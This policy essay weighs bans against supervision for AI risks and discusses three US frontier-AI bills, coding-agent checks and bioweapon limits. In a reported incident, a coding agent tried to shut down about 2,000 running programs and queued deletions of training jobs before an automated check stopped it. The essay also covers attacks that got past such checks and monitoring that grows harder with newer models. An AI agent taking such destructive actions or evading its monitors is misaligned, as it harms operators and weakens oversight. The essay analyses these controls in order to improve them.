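The ban is justified only if the additional harm it prevents outweighs the $9 of value it destroys. If lawmakers don't count the value of illegal use, the ban is better when *H* > $9,000 ÷ (1 − *k* − *e*).

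| Evasion rate | Harm above which a ban is better, catch rate 13.6% | The same, catch rate 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,400 | $81,800 |
| 5% | $11,100 | $150,000 |
| 10% | $11,800 | $900,000 |
| 20% | $13,600 | Never |

A little evasion hardly matters to the case for a ban when supervisors are bad, but it can ruin that case when they are good. Lawmakers seldom know the evasion rate. In San Francisco, for example, five workarounds are known, but calculating a rate would also require the number of face searches police would have run without the ban.

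People evade supervision as well as bans, so a fair comparison counts both kinds of evasion. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. If a quarter of all actions escaped the automated check, its real catch rate would fall from 89% to about 67%, and a ban would prevent more harm as long as fewer than 33% of actions evaded it.

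### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that every harm can be compensated. Over 10,000 actions under the 89% check, there is about a 67% chance that at least one harmful action gets through. That risk is tolerable if the harm is a deleted file with a backup, but the benefits of the other 9,999 actions do not make up for an irreversible disaster. A legislature can usually lift a mistaken ban after a year and lose only that year's benefits. This is a reason to ban an irreversible harm sooner than the formula suggests, although some lost benefits are irreversible too.

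It also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose that many copies of one coding agent take a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful. If the check misses 11% at random, about 110 get through, spread over many customers and months. But the copies share weaknesses, so a bad update could lead all of them to try the same harmful command, and the check would probably catch either all 1,000 attempts or none. If the chance of missing them all is 11%, the average is still 110, but 1,000 failures in one afternoon could overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage.

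The harm rate is usually a guess. If one action in 10,000 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, every dollar figure in the table would be ten times higher. The people who ignore a ban may also be more dangerous than those who obey it. If they are five times as likely to do harm, a 5% evasion rate does as much damage as a 25% rate would if they were no more dangerous than anyone else. However, such people would probably try to get past a supervisor as well.

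Supervisors also stop some harmless actions by mistake. Stopping a tenth of them destroys about $1 of value per action, which doubles the cost of supervision. However, supervision produces records of what went wrong, which people can use to improve the system. A ban produces much less of this information.

### Narrower bans, speed and staff

The ban in the calculation is expensive because it covers every action. If lawmakers can describe the danger precisely, a narrower ban works much better. Suppose 90% of the harmful actions fall within 1% of all actions, such as commands that delete customer data. Banning only that 1% costs 10 cents per action on average and, if everybody obeys, prevents 90% of the harm. Supervising every action with the 89% check prevents slightly less harm and costs ten times as much.

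Once the narrow ban is in place, supervising the remaining actions is worth less, because they account for only a tenth of the harm. The automated check then pays for itself only if each harm costs more than about $11,100, compared with $1,100 without the ban. It therefore makes sense to set the obvious limits before deciding how much supervision to pay for.

The catch rate depends partly on speed. If damage takes a second and a supervisor needs a minute to respond, the supervisor's catch rate is zero, however careful they are. For such harms, a crude automatic limit that stops even a fifth of them is better.

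As technology changes, new products can do the same damage as banned ones while falling outside the ban's wording, which weakens the ban just as evasion does. If 5% of the harmful activity moved outside the wording each year, a ban that started with no gaps would fall behind the 89% check in its third year. This is separate from Kaplow's point that a short-lived rule may not be worth the cost of writing it. But supervision also becomes less effective over time. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor, so a catch rate measured this year may overstate the rate for next year's models.

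Finally, supervision by a regulator depends on money and staff. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that agencies need people who can test a system before use and monitor it later, and funding that continues after the government has announced its strategy. In the United States, this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* judges its $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. If five leading developers each released six models a year (an invented number), CAISI could spend $500,000 on each, provided it did nothing else. A draft bill from June 2026, summarised in the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would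 come to about $3.3 million per model, if Congress then provided the money.

### Five ways to combine limits and supervision

A legislature can ban the most dangerous forms of an activity and require supervision of the rest. The Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons has this structure. So does a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban makes the supervisors' job easier by removing the cases in which their failure would be worst, but only if somebody can recognise those cases. A weapon that targets people is easier to recognise than superintelligence.

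A threshold can instead trigger supervision, as the EU's threshold for training compute does. A law could also require closer supervision after an incident.

A ban lifted by approval forbids everything in a category until an official permits a particular case, as with police use of live face recognition in the EU. The applicant has to show that the case is acceptable.

An automatic stop followed by human review suits fast systems. Anthropic's coding agent uses a small-scale version of this. If the automated check blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve its actions. The user can then focus on a session where something already looks wrong, instead of on hundreds of harmless commands. But the person who takes over may be no better than the testers, so for serious harms the system should stay stopped until someone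 has found the cause.

Limits can also expire unless the legislature renews them. Expiry forces lawmakers to look at new evidence, which helps when technology changes quickly, but a useful limit can lapse because the legislature is busy or deadlocked. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a review on a fixed date but keeping the limit in force until they vote to remove it. The only example in the American proposals is unusual because it would have temporarily limited the states rather than AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

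### The three American bills

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how they combine limits with supervision.

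Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act mostly sets a threshold that triggers supervision. She has revised the bill since she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, but the July version shows the design clearly. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that version's three tiers.

| Developer | Threshold in the July version | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports |
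| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large | The same two measures at $5 billion and $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

About five companies would have fallen into the top tier. Revenue and spending are easy to check and show which firms can afford an audit, but they are poor measures of danger. A small company with an efficient and dangerous model would have had the lightest duties.

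*Independent verification organisations* are private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises an earlier version of the bill for using them instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom similarly said that freezing perfect rules in place "won't work" and favoured a competitive market of verifiers. Coglianese and Crum make the same argument about pace. Competition could produce better tests. But the July version had developers hire their own verifiers, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient, and the government would need enough expertise to notice.

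The other main objection is about who sets the standard. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal standards. The July version went some way towards them. It would have given a new official 180 days to propose or write rules on what a developer's safety framework must contain, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

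That summary also lists "loss of control" among the incidents developers must report, without California's condition that someone die or be injured. The July version added emergency orders, described in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, with which the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's models, even those used only inside the company.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would ban developers from releasing an advanced model until they had permission. Independent verification organisations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to, and launched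 it broadly after the administration gave it "the green light" in July. No statute required either step. Third Way calls the result "ad hoc governance" and wants mandatory checks before release. A statute would at least let developers know in advance what they have to prove.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts differ most when the regulator fails to act. Under the MONITOR Act an unexamined model stays off the market, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it goes on sale unless somebody steps in. The MONITOR Act is therefore safer if the regulator is merely slow. But a regulator with a long queue and impatient developers may start to approve models without looking closely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the pre-release check in a similar proposal would have real force only if CAISI could keep pace with every new frontier model. It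 adds that, because there are only about five leading developers, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

The SAFE AI Act combines outer limits with supervision inside them. The government would set safety standards that models must meet. Its own evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, inside or outside the company. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

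The bill goes furthest on AI that helps build its successors. CAISI could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require them to maintain set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be a fixed limit that requires human control. Limits on inputs, such as chips, would be easier to enforce than limits on the growth of capabilities.

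The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one is a Republican. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties. The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would probably lack the evaluators to tell whether it needed stopping. Some outside scrutiny may come sooner, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

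### The hiring tool

Supervision suits AI hiring tools better than a ban does. A bad hiring decision is serious for the applicant, but an employer can correct a faulty tool, most rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, and people have plenty of time to check a score. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because applicants can't see whether an employer used a tool and inspectors can't visit every employer.

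Proper supervision can take as much time as the tool saves. When it does, employers have little reason to buy the tool unless they only pretend to supervise it and rubber-stamp its output.

Some narrow limits avoid this problem because they impose little burden and need hardly any judgement. A law could bar the use of zip codes as a proxy for race, cap the gap between the average scores of equally qualified groups, or forbid a tool from sending rejections on its own. Such limits matter more when many employers use the same tool.

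For the remaining errors, an employer could combine human review of a sample with an automatic stop. Suppose that a recruiter reads 40 randomly chosen CVs before seeing their scores. If the tool has misjudged three or more of them, the employer must suspend it and find out what went wrong before switching it on again. Assuming the recruiter recognises every mistake, this rule stops the tool about 78% of the time if it misjudges one applicant in ten, and less than 1% of the time if it misjudges one in a hundred. The recruiter still judges each CV in the sample, but a manager cannot ignore the result.

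### A coding agent

A developer can undo most of a coding agent's changes to a local copy of a program, but not the publication of a customer's password. The agent is also fast and valuable. Among Anthropic's business customers, developers who let an automated check replace manual approval complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most productive developers adopted it first.

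A ban on coding agents would therefore have major drawbacks, and requiring human approval for every command would miss many harmful ones. But many of the worst actions are easy to define by where they take effect. The check never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own prohibitions. Users can still decide to run such a command themselves, because the limit applies only to the agent.

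The automated check covers dangers that are harder to list. Inside Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran. A useful ban on shutting down programs would be hard to write, because developers routinely need to do it.

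Firms can also improve such a check faster than a legislature can amend a law. During a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic attacks that got past the check. Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, so the figures do not describe everyday use. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. A law on coding agents could sensibly require a few fixed limits on irreversible actions and regular outside tests of the check's catch rate, and leave its design to the firm. People would then review the plan for a whole task and the rare changes to live systems, where their judgement is most useful.

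### A model that could help make a biological weapon

A fixed limit is preferable when a general-purpose model could contribute to enormous, irreversible harm and few people would lose anything if it refused to help with the most dangerous steps. A limit on releasing such a model is also less likely to fail than supervision after release, because it has to bind only a handful of developers, whom inspectors can identify, while supervision has to catch every dangerous request from a very large number of users.

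A ban on AI models that could help make biological weapons is hard to define, because evaluators can't easily prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a ban on any help with biology would obstruct medical research. A ban that lifts once a model is approved handles this better than a permanent one. Before release, the developer would have to show that the model adds little to what a weapon-maker could already do, or that its safeguards withstand determined attempts to defeat them. Approved laboratories could use a less restricted version under supervision. Approval has to come before a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run a copy unsupervised.

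Evasion would come mainly from abroad. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American models. An American limit alone might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months. That would give governments some time to prepare, but a lasting limit would need China's agreement.

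Developers and legislators also disagree about when the government may block a model. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill by Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the draft covers imminent, catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and that critics say it would let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable.

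Any threshold for severe harm is open to that accusation, and a number protects developers from arbitrary orders. The word "imminent" is more worrying. It suits a cyberattack that is about to happen, but somebody might use a model's advice on a pathogen two years after the model's release. By the time officials could show that an attack was imminent, blocking the model might no longer prevent it. Jacobs has similarly described the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger", so for this threat the bill's tests before release matter more than its power to stop a model afterwards.
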